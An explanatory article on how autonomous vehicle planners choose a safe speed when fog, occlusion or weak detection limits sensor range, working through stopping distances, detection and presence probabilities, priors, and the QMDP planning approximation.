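# How autonomous vehicles choose a speed when a hazard may lie beyond sensor range

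## Sensor range, stopping distance and the choice of speed

An autonomous vehicle sometimes has to choose a speed when it cannot detect far enough ahead to establish that the road is clear. Suppose one is driving along a motorway in fog, and its sensors can detect a stopped vehicle no more than 60 metres away. A broken-down van may be standing in the lane beyond that distance, but the sensor readings would be the same if the lane were empty. If the car keeps to its usual motorway speed and the van is there, it will have to brake violently and may still hit it. If it slows right down and the road is empty, it will delay its passengers unnecessarily, and will do so again in the next patch of fog.

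Fog poses the same problem for human drivers. On 10 November 2026, two pileups in dense fog on the motorway between Sofia and Burgas killed at least 12 people, according to ABC News' *At least 12 people killed in crashes on a foggy Bulgarian motorway* (2026). But for an autonomous vehicle, somebody has to write the choice of speed down in advance, as a rule or formula that the planner (the software that picks the speed) can apply. Naghshvar, Sadek and Wiggers (2018), of the chip maker Qualcomm, tested this choice in *Risk-averse Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving under Uncertainty*. They simulated an ego vehicle (the car whose speed is being chosen) with a desired speed of 105 km/h, placed a stationary object in its path 400 metres ahead, and varied the distance at which the car could detect it.

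### What limits the range

Sensor range is the distance at which the vehicle detects a given object with a stated probability. It depends on the object and the conditions as much as on the hardware, and the figure means little without the probability. Naghshvar and colleagues set theirs at 10%, so at their sensor range the car misses nine stationary objects out of ten. Detection usually becomes less likely with distance, but stopping distances are easier to work with if we assume that the car detects a stopped vehicle with probability 1 up to a distance R and never beyond it.

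Weather and light are the most familiar limits on sensor range. Fog and heavy rain weaken the signals that reach the sensors, darkness leaves cameras with less light, and a low sun blinds them. In *GSRAIN* (2026), a driving system approaching a stationary vehicle reacted later in simulated rain than in clear weather. Rain and snow also make the road slippery. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) concludes that a vehicle needs to detect obstacles earlier in bad weather because its braking distance is longer, but is likely to detect them later.

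Occlusion occurs when a truck, a parked van, a bend or the top of a hill blocks the line of sight, and improving the car's own detector will not help. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, cite 11 occasions in Apple's 2023 report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles on which an obstructed sensor view forced the safety driver to take over. In their simulation, a car approaches a crest and its sensor range shrinks from 50 metres to 15 as the road curves away. If the map shows the crest, the planner can work out in advance where the view will end, which it cannot do for fog.

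Detection can also be weak, so that the vehicle fails to register an object even in clear air with nothing in the way. Stationary objects are a well-known example. A radar measures how fast each reflecting surface is approaching, and when the radar is moving, the car's own motion determines that rate for everything fixed to the ground. *RaMOD* (2026), a paper on radar detection of moving objects, explains that a parked vehicle therefore resembles a guardrail or a building by this measure. Suppressing static returns removes the clutter, but it also removes the stopped car and even some moving road users, mainly those ahead who are travelling in the same direction at a much lower speed.

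A car that responds to every faint sensor return will brake for things that are not there. Ford faced this problem with its adaptive cruise control, which holds a car's speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), an investigation by the US road safety regulator, Ford designed the function to ignore reported stationary objects at 62 mph (100 km/h) and above because of possible false detections at long distance. At those speeds, the cruise control's effective range for a stopped car was therefore zero, whatever the sensors had detected. The cars were partially automated, and their drivers were supposed to be watching the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two night-time crashes in 2024 in which such cars struck stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, with no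 record of braking by the driver or the system.

### Stopping distance

Two things happen between the moment the van comes into range and the moment the car stands still. For a short response time, ρ (the Greek letter rho, in seconds), the computer processes the detection and the brakes take hold, while the car carries on at its speed v (in metres per second). It covers v·ρ metres. Then it brakes. If it loses speed at a constant rate b (in metres per second squared), it takes v/b seconds to reach zero, at an average speed of v/2, and so covers v²/(2b) metres. Adding the two parts gives

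stopping distance = v·ρ + v²/(2b)

The car can stop for an object at the edge of its view only if this distance is no greater than R. Setting the two equal and solving for v gives the highest speed that passes:

v = −ρb + √(ρ²b² + 2bR)

Naghshvar and colleagues use a response time of 0.25 seconds and two braking rates: 4 m/s², which they label safe, and 8 m/s², the most the car can do. Here the lower rate represents a comfortable stop and the higher one an emergency stop. With a range of 60 metres, the car can stop comfortably from about 20.9 m/s (75 km/h). In the same fog and with the same sensors, it can travel at about 29 m/s (105 km/h) if an emergency stop is acceptable. A safe speed therefore depends on both the sensor range and how hard one is prepared to brake if the van is there.

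The other inputs are less certain than they look. A reaction time of a quarter of a second is short. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses one second for a human driver, which would reduce the two speeds to 18.3 and 24 m/s. The same paper notes that interference with the perception software can lengthen a vehicle's reaction time. The formula in the Qualcomm paper also assumes that the car is still accelerating at 2 m/s² while it reacts, which lowers the comfortable speed from 20.9 to 20.4 m/s.

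Friction matters more, because it limits how hard a car can brake. *VLM-CASE* (2026), a method for adapting safety margins to road conditions, caps the available deceleration at μg or the mechanical limit of the brakes, whichever is smaller, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². *On the Assessment of Sensitivity* puts μ at 0.75 for dry asphalt, which allows 7.4 m/s², so the emergency figure of 8 m/s² is slightly optimistic even on a dry road. If μ falls to 0.4, the tyres can deliver only 3.9 m/s², and a car that entered the fog at 29 m/s, a speed chosen on the assumption of emergency braking, needs 115 metres to stop.

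*VLM-CASE* also lengthens the gap to a vehicle ahead when the view is poor. The extra distance allows for greater uncertainty about where hazards are, although poor perception does not change the physics of stopping. The gap grows slightly when the view is moderately reduced and much more when the loss is severe. Regulators also have to assume a braking rate. UNECE, the United Nations body behind many international vehicle rules, assumes 5 m/s² for automated lane keeping and therefore permits 80 km/h with a detection range of 60 metres.

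### Required deceleration and jerk

It is often more useful to turn the formula round. Instead of fixing the braking and asking for the speed, fix the speed and ask how hard the car would have to brake if an object appeared exactly at the edge of its view. This is the required deceleration:

b(v) = v²/(2(R − ρv))

The term R − ρv is the distance still left when the brakes take hold. With a response time of 0.25 seconds, the formula gives these values in m/s²:

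| Speed | R = 40 m | R = 60 m | R = 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 5.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 9.3 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| 29.2 m/s (105 km/h) | 13.0 | 8.1 | 4.6 |

Required deceleration grows faster than the square of the speed, because a faster car also covers more of the sensor range before it starts to brake. With a range of 60 metres, going from 54 to 90 km/h nearly triples it. If the required deceleration exceeds what the brakes and road surface allow, the car will hit the hazard, possibly at considerable speed. A car travelling at 105 km/h with 50 metres of range needs only about ten metres more to stop, but it still hits the van at about 47 km/h because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres.

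According to Naghshvar and colleagues, a planner that assumes a clear road cannot avoid the crash if their 105 km/h car has a sensor range below 53 metres. That limit matches the braking distance at 8 m/s² with no response time. Adding their own quarter-second response time raises it to 60.5 metres.

Deceleration measures how hard a car brakes, and jerk measures how suddenly its braking changes. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³, so it is zero under steady braking, however hard. A car that goes from no braking to 8 m/s² in half a second has a jerk of 16 m/s³, which passengers feel as a lurch. If it takes two seconds to reach the same deceleration, the jerk is 4 m/s³.

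Braking with low jerk lengthens the stopping distance. The stopping formula leaves out this extra distance because it applies only to brakes that reach full strength at once. If a car at 20.9 m/s increases its deceleration evenly to 4 m/s² over one second, it travels about 10 metres further before it stops. A planner therefore has to choose a speed below 20.9 m/s if the car must stop smoothly within 60 metres.

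### Beliefs, scenarios and costs

To choose a speed when there may be a van ahead, the planner needs a way to represent uncertainty about the road. The usual way is to list the possible states of the road, called scenarios, and give each one a probability. In the fog case, two scenarios are enough, one with a van at the edge of view and one with a clear road. The set of probabilities is the planner's belief. It might put 10% on the van and 90% on the clear road. Estimating these probabilities is a separate problem, and it is harder than it looks.

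The standard model for acting on a belief is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the planner receives only sensor readings that depend on the true state, not the state itself. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on earlier history. At each step, the planner picks an action based on its current belief, such as braking slightly or holding speed. The car moves, the sensors return a new reading, and the planner revises its belief.

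A car that slows down now reaches the unseen stretch of road at a lower speed and can inspect it while a gentle stop is still possible. Unlike a simple bet on whether a hazard such as a van lies ahead, a good solution to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) takes this benefit into account before the new sensor reading arrives.

However, good solutions are hard to compute. Naghshvar and colleagues call the exact solution computationally intractable. Nyberg and colleagues say that approximate solvers, which sample possible futures, handle rare events badly. A van stopped in a motorway lane is a rare event. If its probability is one in a thousand and the solver samples a hundred futures at random, there is a 90% chance that none of them includes the van.

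The planner also needs a cost function, which compares possible drives by assigning each a number, with lower numbers being better. The one in the Qualcomm paper is a weighted sum of penalties for safety, comfort and progress. The safety penalties apply to crashes, by an amount that depends on speed, and to closeness to other vehicles. The comfort penalties apply to hard braking and jerk, and the progress penalty to any departure from the desired speed. Nyberg and colleagues use a simpler function, jerk² + λ(v − v_desired)², added up over time, where λ is the weight on progress. They set λ to 1, so driving 5 m/s below the desired speed adds as much to the total per second as a jerk of 5 m/s³.

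Safety is missing from that expression because they handle it with a separate rule, which forbids the planner from choosing any plan that could end in a collision, however well it scores. If a planner instead gives a crash a finite penalty, however large, a small enough chance of one can be worth taking to save time. Ruling out crashes altogether prevents that trade-off, but the planner then depends entirely on its list of what could happen. Both designs must still weigh delay against discomfort, and Nyberg and colleagues concede that this trade-off is "inherently subjective".

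### The two extreme policies

One way to avoid probabilities is to assume that the road beyond sensor range is clear. The car then drives at its desired speed until it detects something. The assumption is correct on most stretches of road, most of the time, and does no harm there. When it is wrong, the car relies on its brakes to avoid a collision. At the crest in the simulation by Nyberg and colleagues, the planner that ignored the hidden stretch kept close to its target of 15 m/s as its range fell to 15 metres. It would then have needed to brake at about 9.4 m/s², after a delay of 0.2 seconds, to stop for a car just out of sight. The vehicle could brake at only 5 m/s² and failed to stop in time.

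The opposite policy is to assume that an object always stands at the edge of view. Taş and Stiller (2018), in *Limited Visibility and Uncertainty Aware Motion Planning for Automated Driving*, represent this object as a stationary virtual vehicle for which the car must always be able to stop. With 60 metres of range and comfortable braking, the car must drive at 75 km/h instead of 105, which adds two and a quarter minutes to ten kilometres of fog. At 15 metres of range, it must slow to 36 km/h. The car loses time on every foggy stretch, though almost none of them contains a stationary object, and a car doing 36 km/h on a motorway may be a hazard to vehicles behind it.

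The pessimistic policy is also less safe than it sounds. It protects the car only if the sensors can see as far as the planner assumes, so Taş and Stiller assume that they miss nothing within a set range. If R is instead the distance at which the car detects one stopped vehicle in ten, the car will usually detect a stopped vehicle later, with less distance left to brake. The policy doesn't specify how hard the car may brake, either. A planner that always assumes there is a van at 60 metres, but allows an emergency stop at 8 m/s², will drive at 29 m/s, almost the same speed as a planner that assumes there is no van.

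Still, if braking is limited to a comfortable level, the two policies give very different speeds, and the better choice depends on how often a van is there and how bad a violent stop or a crash is compared with a two-minute delay. A policy between the two requires an estimate of how often a van is there, and the lack of any detection so far is some evidence about that.

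## From a missed detection to a probability that something is there

The lack of a detection is good evidence of a clear road only if the car would probably have detected a van had one been there. It almost certainly would have at 20 metres in clear air, but not at 200 metres in thick fog, where the lack of a detection is no evidence. For cases in between, the planner needs the detection probability, d, which is the chance that the car detects an object at a given distance if the object is there.

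### Detection curves

Plotting d against distance for one object in one set of conditions gives a detection curve, which starts near 1 close to the car and falls towards 0 farther away. The fall is gradual because the signal from an object weakens with distance while the noise in the sensor does not. *Systematic Analysis of the Sensor Coverage of Automated Vehicles* (2020) models this by calculating each sensor's signal-to-noise ratio and converting it into a detection probability. For sunny conditions, it assumes a 50% chance of detection when the signal is ten times as strong as the noise.

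Sensor range is one point on this curve, and the choice of point matters a great deal. As an illustration, suppose that the chance of detecting a stopped van in a certain fog is

d(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((x − 60)/8))

where x is the distance in metres. The chance is 50% at 60 metres, 10% at 78 metres and 90% at 42 metres. With a response time of 0.25 seconds and comfortable braking at 4 m/s², a planner that uses the 10% range can drive at 86 km/h, and one that uses the 90% range can drive at 63 km/h. The fog, the van and the detector are the same in both cases.

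Published ranges use different criteria. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) uses the distance at which average precision for cars falls to 0.50. Average precision combines missed cars with false alarms, so this is only roughly a 50% detection range. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 220 metres for one of its lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses. At that distance, the lidar gets at least three returns from a test target that reflects 10% of the light, but this doesn't give the chance of recognising a van.

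A camera-based detector usually attaches a confidence score to each object it reports, and the vehicle treats the object as detected if the score passes a threshold. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Perception Characteristics Distance* why this makes the detector's range hard to determine. In their example, a detector follows a car on a highway with scores of 0.90 or more at close range. Beyond about 70 metres the scores fluctuate and briefly drop as low as 0.24, so with a threshold of 0.4 the vehicle would detect the car ahead only intermittently.

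Their own measure makes the choices explicit by defining range as the farthest distance at which a score has more than a stated probability of passing a stated threshold. The score combines the detector's confidence with how accurately it locates the object. They suggest setting both the probability and the threshold at 0.1 to 0.3 for emergency braking for pedestrians, because a miss is so dangerous, and at 0.6 to 0.9 for tasks that false detections would disrupt, such as lane keeping at high speed. The same camera on the same road would then have quite different ranges for the two kinds of task.

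### Rain, darkness, fog and snow

Jiang and colleagues measured these distances on a test track in Virginia where towers can produce artificial rain. A camera on a car recorded a red saloon and a dummy pedestrian from 4 to 250 metres away. The team ran five published object detectors on the images without retraining them and averaged each detector's range over many settings of the two thresholds. The table gives the mean range across the five detectors in metres, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

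| Condition | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80 (60–105) | 22 (14–27) |
| Rain, daylight | 61 (43–87) | 19 (8–35) |
| Rain, night | 23 (4–37) | 12 (5–24) |
| Rain, night, street lights | 29 (5–37) | 7 (3–14) |

Compared with clear daylight, rain in daylight shortened the average range for the car by about a quarter, and rain at night shortened it by about 70%. There was no dry test at night, so it is unclear how much of the second loss came from darkness. The pedestrian was much harder to detect than the car in every condition. Among the detectors, Deformable DETR had the longest range for the car in clear daylight, at 105 metres, but the shortest in rain at night, at 4 metres. The ratios are more useful than the distances, since a carmaker would adapt its detector to its own camera. The paper reports the rainfall inconsistently, as 64 mm per hour in one place and as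 20 and 40 mm per hour in another.

Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, tested darkness separately, using a camera and a long-range radar of the kind used in production cars. (Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars in Europe.) They drove towards target vehicles on a proving ground and measured the true distance to within 2 cm by satellite positioning. They then calculated how often each sensor detected the target in each ten-metre band, which gives a detection curve. At night the camera detected targets much less often and misjudged their distance and speed, while the radar hardly changed. In daylight, the camera also missed more targets at 100 to 150 metres when they stood at a different angle. The tests did not cover glare or bad weather.

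Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset of driving in fog, models the fraction that remains as e^(−2αR), where R is the distance to the object and α is the density of the fog. It defines visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air, which makes α about 3 divided by the visibility. For an object at 60 metres, the returning pulse has about 11% of its clear-air strength in the dataset's light fog (visibility 165 metres) and less than 0.1% in its dense fog (visibility 50 metres). Droplets close to the car also scatter light back into the sensor, and this false return can mask the real one.

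Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, measured how close a car had to get to a stationary vehicle in heavy fog before a standard detector registered it. The car carried two roof-mounted lidars and approached from more than 50 metres away on a closed track. Across six fog scenarios, the detector first registered the vehicle at between 27 and 47 metres. The lidars scanned about 14 times a second, so each figure is the distance of the first success in a series of attempts, and the distance at which any single scan would reliably detect the vehicle must be shorter. Before the first success, the detector either missed the vehicle or reported a false object in a clump of fog, with its usual confidence scores, so nothing in its output showed that it was failing.

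Lee therefore tries to estimate the range from the fog, by measuring how quickly the returns from droplets fade within three metres of the car. Combined with other features of the same returns, this rate of fading predicted the first detection distance with an average error of 2 metres. Fog density alone did barely better than guessing the average distance. The formula that converts density into range also uses the wrong constant for Lee's stated contrast threshold of 5%. It uses 3.912, which is the constant for a 2% threshold. The constant for 5% is about 3.0, which would reduce Lee's estimates for the densest recordings from 17 to 19 metres down to 13 to 15.

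Percentages for "fog" in general are less helpful. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, reports that fog reduces lidar range by about 25%, but also that lidar returned no points from beyond 20 metres when visibility was 50 metres. Those two figures can't describe the same fog. The review gives a loss of about 30% for rain of 45 mm per hour. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* puts lidar's chance of detecting distant objects in heavy rain below 50%. In heavy fog, the two lidar-radar systems compared in *ATN3D* (2026) lost 26% and 28% of their average precision between short and long range, and the drop was especially sharp for small objects.

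Bad weather affects radar less, but heavy rain can still weaken its signal. Smith and colleagues ran an outdoor site for Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office from January 2022 to March 2024, with radars, lidars and cameras pointed at fixed targets up to 250 metres away. In October 2022, a downpour of over 100 mm per hour, with some hail, cut the radar signal from a target at 175 metres to about a hundredth of its normal strength, and the target almost disappeared. Lighter rain later that day, at less than 7 mm per hour, left drops on the window in front of a camera, which at times blurred the image more than the downpour had. All three kinds of sensor took time to recover after the heavy rain stopped. The team measured signal strength and sharpness, so their results do not directly give the probability of detecting a car.

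There are fewer figures for snow and glare. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that snowflakes reflect lidar pulses, creating false detections, and that snow builds up on the sensors. As fog cleared after sunrise at the British site, changing light made a camera overexpose the white parts of its target, and the sharpness readings became unstable.

### Repeated frames

A sensor that misses the van in one frame may detect it in the next. If the chance of detection is d in every frame and the frames are independent, the chance of missing the van n times in a row is (1 − d)^n, so the chance of at least one detection is

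1 − (1 − d)^n

If the chance d of detecting a hazard in one frame is 0.1, the chance of detecting it at least once in ten frames is 65%. It takes 22 frames to reach 90% and 44 to reach 99%. At 14 frames per second, ten frames take 0.7 seconds, and a car travelling at 75 km/h covers 15 metres in that time. Because d rises as the car gets closer, a more accurate calculation uses a different chance of a miss for each frame and multiplies them together.

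This build-up makes a weak detector look strong by assuming that the frames are independent, which they usually aren't. Two frames taken a fourteenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, and the same software processes both. If the detector misses the van in the first frame because the van is dark, dirty and parked at an odd angle, it will probably miss it in the second for the same reason. A drop of water can stay on the camera window for minutes. NHTSA has tested sensors with permanent and semi-permanent damage or wear, which can affect every frame until somebody cleans or repairs the sensor. At high speed, Ford's cruise control ignores stationary objects by design, so no number of extra frames would help.

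Suppose, for example, that half of all stopped vans are easy to detect, with d = 0.19, and half are hard, with d = 0.01. The average is still 0.1. After ten frames, the car has detected 88% of the easy vans but only 10% of the hard ones, or 49% overall, compared with 65% if d were 0.1 for every van. After 44 frames, it has detected 68% instead of 99%. Nearly all the vans it has still missed are hard ones, so further frames add little.

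Detection can even get worse as a car gets closer. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* describes a road test in which a car drove at 10 mph towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. The detector's confidence score for the sign was high at first, but then collapsed and became erratic.

The same reasoning applies to combining sensors. If two independent sensors each have a 10% chance of detecting the van, there is a 19% chance that at least one detects it. In fog, a camera and a lidar are far from independent, because the same droplets degrade both. Adding a radar helps more, since it tends to fail for other reasons.

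Many systems also require several detections before they treat an object as real. If d, the chance of detecting the van in a single frame, is 0.1 and the car requires three detections in ten independent frames, its chance of registering the van is 7%, compared with 65% if one detection is enough. A detection probability is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with the number of frames and the rule for confirming an object.

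### From detection probability to presence probability

So far we have assumed that the van is there. The planner instead has to estimate the presence probability, p, which is the chance that a van is there even though the sensors have detected nothing. It depends on d and on the prior, π, which is the chance of a van being there as estimated before the car looked.

Imagine a million similar stretches of road, with a prior of 1 in 10,000. A hundred of them contain a van. If d = 0.1, the car detects ten of these vans and misses 90. It also detects nothing on the 999,900 clear stretches, assuming that it makes no false detections. Of the 999,990 stretches without a detection, 90 contain a van, so p is about 0.00009. The general formula, a case of Bayes' rule, is

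p = π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

The numerator is the chance that a van is there and the car misses it. The denominator is the chance that the car detects nothing, either because it misses the van or because no van is there. The table gives p for several priors and three detection probabilities, including the 0.65 that would result from ten independent frames.

| Prior π | d = 0.1 | d = 0.65 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
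| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00009 | 0.000035 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.00035 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.009 | 0.0035 | 0.001 |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.012 |

When d is small, failing to detect anything barely changes p. Beyond the sensor range, d is close to 0, so p stays close to the prior. In fog, most of the road ahead is beyond that range, so the planner relies almost entirely on the prior there.

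Overestimating d is dangerous because it makes p too low. Smith and colleagues give the example of a camera whose range drops from 100 metres to 20 in heavy rain. A vehicle that kept using the clear-weather d would calculate a p that is far too low and "falsely infer that there are no obstacles present" beyond 20 metres. Treating correlated frames as independent also makes p too low. In the example with easy and hard vans, 44 frames without a detection should cut the presence probability to about a third of the prior, but a planner that assumed independence would cut it to a hundredth.

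The prior also has to refer to a specific stretch of road. If there is one stopped vehicle per 100 kilometres on average, the chance of one in a given ten metres is 1 in 10,000, but the chance of one somewhere in the next kilometre is about 1 in 100.

### The weight of 0.1 in the Qualcomm paper

Naghshvar and colleagues set their sensor range at the distance where the probability of detection is 10%. Immediately afterwards, they describe the two scenarios their planner considers: a stationary object at the sensor range, with a weight of 0.1, and a clear road, with a weight of 0.9. They do not explain the weights or mention a prior. The 0.1 seems to come from the 10%, but the 10% is the chance of detecting an object if one is there, whereas the planner uses the 0.1 as the chance that an object is there.

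With d = 0.1, Bayes' rule gives a presence probability of 0.1 only if the prior is 0.11. The planner decides every half second, so at 20 m/s the car advances ten metres between decisions, and each time the planner considers an object at the new edge of its range. A prior of 0.11 for each ten metres means a stationary object about every 90 metres, which is unusually dense. Even the simulated road had only one object in 400 metres. Spread evenly over 40 ten-metre stretches, this gives a prior of 0.025 and a presence probability of 0.023.

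If a better detector raises d at a given distance from 0.1 to 0.9 and the car still detects nothing, an object is less likely to be there. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the presence probability falls from 0.00009 to 0.00001. A weight equal to the detection probability would instead rise to 0.9. The paper uses only one value, so the problem doesn't arise there, but it would for anyone who applied the same step to another sensor range.

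One reasonable defence of 0.1 is that it is a deliberate safety margin. Hitting a stopped van is far worse than being delayed, and estimates of rare events are unreliable, so a cautious designer might well give the van more weight than its probability. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the margin is a factor of about 1,100. For a planner that compares average costs, this has the same effect as using the true probability and multiplying all the costs in the van scenario by about 1,200 relative to those in the clear one.

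The planner's cost function already includes a crash penalty, and the rule that picks the action has a separate term for risk. Inflating the weight as well makes it hard to tell how cautious the planner is, or why. A designer who thinks the crash penalty is too low would do better to raise it than to inflate the weight.

Another possible defence is computational. Naghshvar and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it searches rare but critical events separately, so random sampling cannot miss them. But the method searches every scenario with a probability above zero, so it could examine the van scenario just as thoroughly and then give it a weight of 0.00009.

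A fixed weight of 0.1 does not reflect the base rate, which is how often there is really something on the road. The weight would be the same on an empty motorway at night as on a shopping street full of delivery vans, and it would not change if the car received a report of a breakdown one kilometre ahead. Because the weight is not an estimate of anything, nobody can test it against data.

### Where priors can come from

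Road layout is the most readily available source because many autonomous vehicles carry detailed maps. Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2018), in *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, use a map to find the parts of each lane that the car cannot see. They place thousands of hypothetical vehicles evenly along those parts, give each a random speed between 0 and 12 m/s, and project their motion 1.5 seconds ahead. The risk is high wherever many of them land in the car's path. In simulated left turns at junctions, this method reduced the collision rate by a factor of 4.8 compared with a planner that considered only the vehicles it could see.

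Their even spread is a prior about where a hidden vehicle would be if there is one, but it doesn't give the probability that there is one. The simulation uses the same density of possible vehicles on every unseen stretch, and a separate setting determines how heavily the planner weighs them against its speed. They chose that setting as a good compromise between safety and efficiency, so it implicitly includes the base rate. They do point out that a better distribution could replace the even one if information were available.

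A map can also narrow down what might be hidden. In *Estimating Visibility from Alternate Perspectives for Motion Planning with Occlusions*, Gilhuly, Sadeghi and Smith (2024) divide the surroundings into small cells and use the map to decide whether an unseen cell could contain a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. They discard cells from which nobody could reach the vehicle's path in time, given the top speed of each kind of road user. Without a map, they assume the worst. They also assume that the sensors make no errors, so they account for pedestrians hidden behind something but not for those the sensors fail to detect.

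Traffic counts can supply the missing rate for moving vehicles. If 600 vehicles an hour use a lane at 60 km/h, the lane holds an average of ten per kilometre. If they arrive at random, the chance that at least one is in a hidden 20-metre stretch is about 18%. At three in the morning, with 30 vehicles an hour, it is about 1%. A fixed weight cannot reflect this difference, in which time of day alone changes the prior at the same bend by a factor of 18.

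For stopped vehicles, the prior depends on how often they stop and how long they stay. Suppose that a vehicle breaks down in the lane on a given kilometre of motorway once every 1,000 hours and stays there for half an hour. The chance of finding one at a random moment is then 1 in 2,000 for that kilometre and 1 in 200,000 for any given ten metres of it. The prior of 1 in 10,000 used above would be 20 times higher than this. A road operator that logs breakdowns could provide real values for how often they happen and how long they last.

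A fleet of vehicles could also count obstacles. At one obstacle per 100 kilometres, it would pass about 100 in 10,000 kilometres, enough for a rough overall rate. Dividing that count by road type, hour and weather would soon leave too few obstacles in each category to estimate separate rates. The fleet can also count only the obstacles it detects. If its sensors miss half of them, the estimate will be half the true rate unless somebody corrects for d.

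The prior and the detection probability are not independent. Fog makes vehicles harder to detect and also causes crashes that leave them standing in the road, as in the pileups near Sofia. A prior based on average conditions is therefore too low in fog, when the planner relies on it most. Observing other traffic partly corrects for this. If a car ahead has just driven through the unseen stretch without braking or swerving, there is probably nothing in that lane, whatever the general rate of hazards.

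### Detected objects that may not exist

The reverse error is a detection with no object behind it. Here the planner needs the existence probability, which is the chance that a detected object is real. If f is the chance that the detector reports a van in a frame when no van is there, Bayes' rule gives

existence probability = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With a prior of 1 in 10,000, a detection probability of 0.1 and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that the van is real after one detection is only about 1%. A second detection raises it to 50% and a third to 99%, if the errors are independent. This is why a car shouldn't brake hard for a single faint return at the edge of its range, and why waiting for confirmation is tempting even though it shortens the range. But false alarms can persist from frame to frame, just as misses can, so repeated detections are weaker evidence than they would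 be if the errors were independent.

*Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (Taş and Stiller, 2020) proposes a planner that uses the existence probability directly. The paper calls a suspected false detection a "phantom", a word that other papers use for a hidden road user. A conventional planner treats every reported object as real, so it brakes or swerves when a phantom appears and abandons the manoeuvre when the phantom vanishes, often within half a second. The proposed planner computes two plans together, one that ignores the object and one that treats it as real. The plans share their first section, which is the only part the car drives before replanning, and the existence probability determines how much each plan influences that section. The car therefore slows slightly for an object that is probably not real, and builds up to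 normal braking if later frames confirm the object.

The paper includes no experiments, and there is a problem with its weights. For ignoring the object and for treating it as real, they are

w_ignore = (1 − p_e)·TN + p_e·FP

w_real = p_e·TP + (1 − p_e)·FN

where p_e is the existence probability and the other symbols are the detector's rates of true negatives, false positives, true positives and false negatives. FP and FN appear to have changed places, because as printed the two weights do not generally add up to 1. With the two swapped back they do, but w_real is then the chance that the detector reports an object, which is not the chance that the object exists. This resembles the confusion in the Qualcomm paper. The difference is small for a good detector. At the edge of the sensor range, with a detection probability of 0.1 and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, an object with an existence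 probability of 0.2 would get a weight of about 0.02. If the existence probability already takes the detector's errors into account, the weights should simply be 1 − p_e and p_e.

Taş and Stiller require that the car can always come to a full stop before reaching the object, however unlikely the object is to exist. The weights apply only while that remains possible, so the existence probability has no influence on safety. How long the planner can wait for more evidence depends on the car's speed. With a sensor range of 60 metres and emergency braking at 8 m/s², a car doing 75 km/h needs about 33 metres to stop, so it can continue for 1.3 seconds after the first detection, or about 18 lidar frames, before it has to brake. A car doing 105 km/h needs slightly more than 60 metres, so it would have to brake as hard as it can at the first detection, even if the object probably doesn't exist.

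## How a risk-averse planner picks a speed, step by step

The planner needs a rule for turning the presence probability into a speed. Naghshvar and colleagues call theirs RA-QMDP, for "risk-averse QMDP". Every half second, the planner simulates braking, holding speed and accelerating in each of a few scenarios. It scores each action by its average result, minus a penalty for how much the result varies between scenarios, and picks the action with the highest score.

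### The QMDP shortcut

A full solution to a POMDP has to plan for every sequence of sensor readings the car might receive. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a much cheaper approximation called QMDP. It assumes that the planner is uncertain about the true state now but will know it after the next action. From then on, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which the state is always known. The letter Q is the usual symbol for the value of taking a particular action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. For a belief b and an action a, the approximation is

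Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) · Q_MDP(s, a)

where b(s) is the probability of state s, Q_MDP(s, a) is the value of the action if s is the true state, and the sum runs over all the states. Values here are costs with a minus sign, so higher is better. If there is a 10% chance of a van at the edge of view, the value of holding speed is 90% of its value on a clear road plus 10% of its value with the van there. In the van scenario, the simulated car knows about the van from the next step onwards and brakes as well as it can.

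The QMDP assumption makes the future look better than it is, so the result is an upper bound on the true value (*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, 2014). *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) describes a guessing game whose true value is 0.5. Under the QMDP assumption, waiting one turn would reveal the answer, so waiting looks better than guessing and is worth almost 1. For the car in fog, the same assumption means the planner assigns no value to slowing down to get a better look.

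Wei, Dolan and colleagues had already applied QMDP to driving in 2011, in *A Point-based MDP for Robust Single-Lane Autonomous Driving Behavior under Uncertainties*. They used it to control a car in a single lane, allowing for sensor noise, limited perception and the behaviour of other vehicles. In simulation, how conservatively the car drove depended on the planner's confidence in its perception. They also tested the planner on the road.

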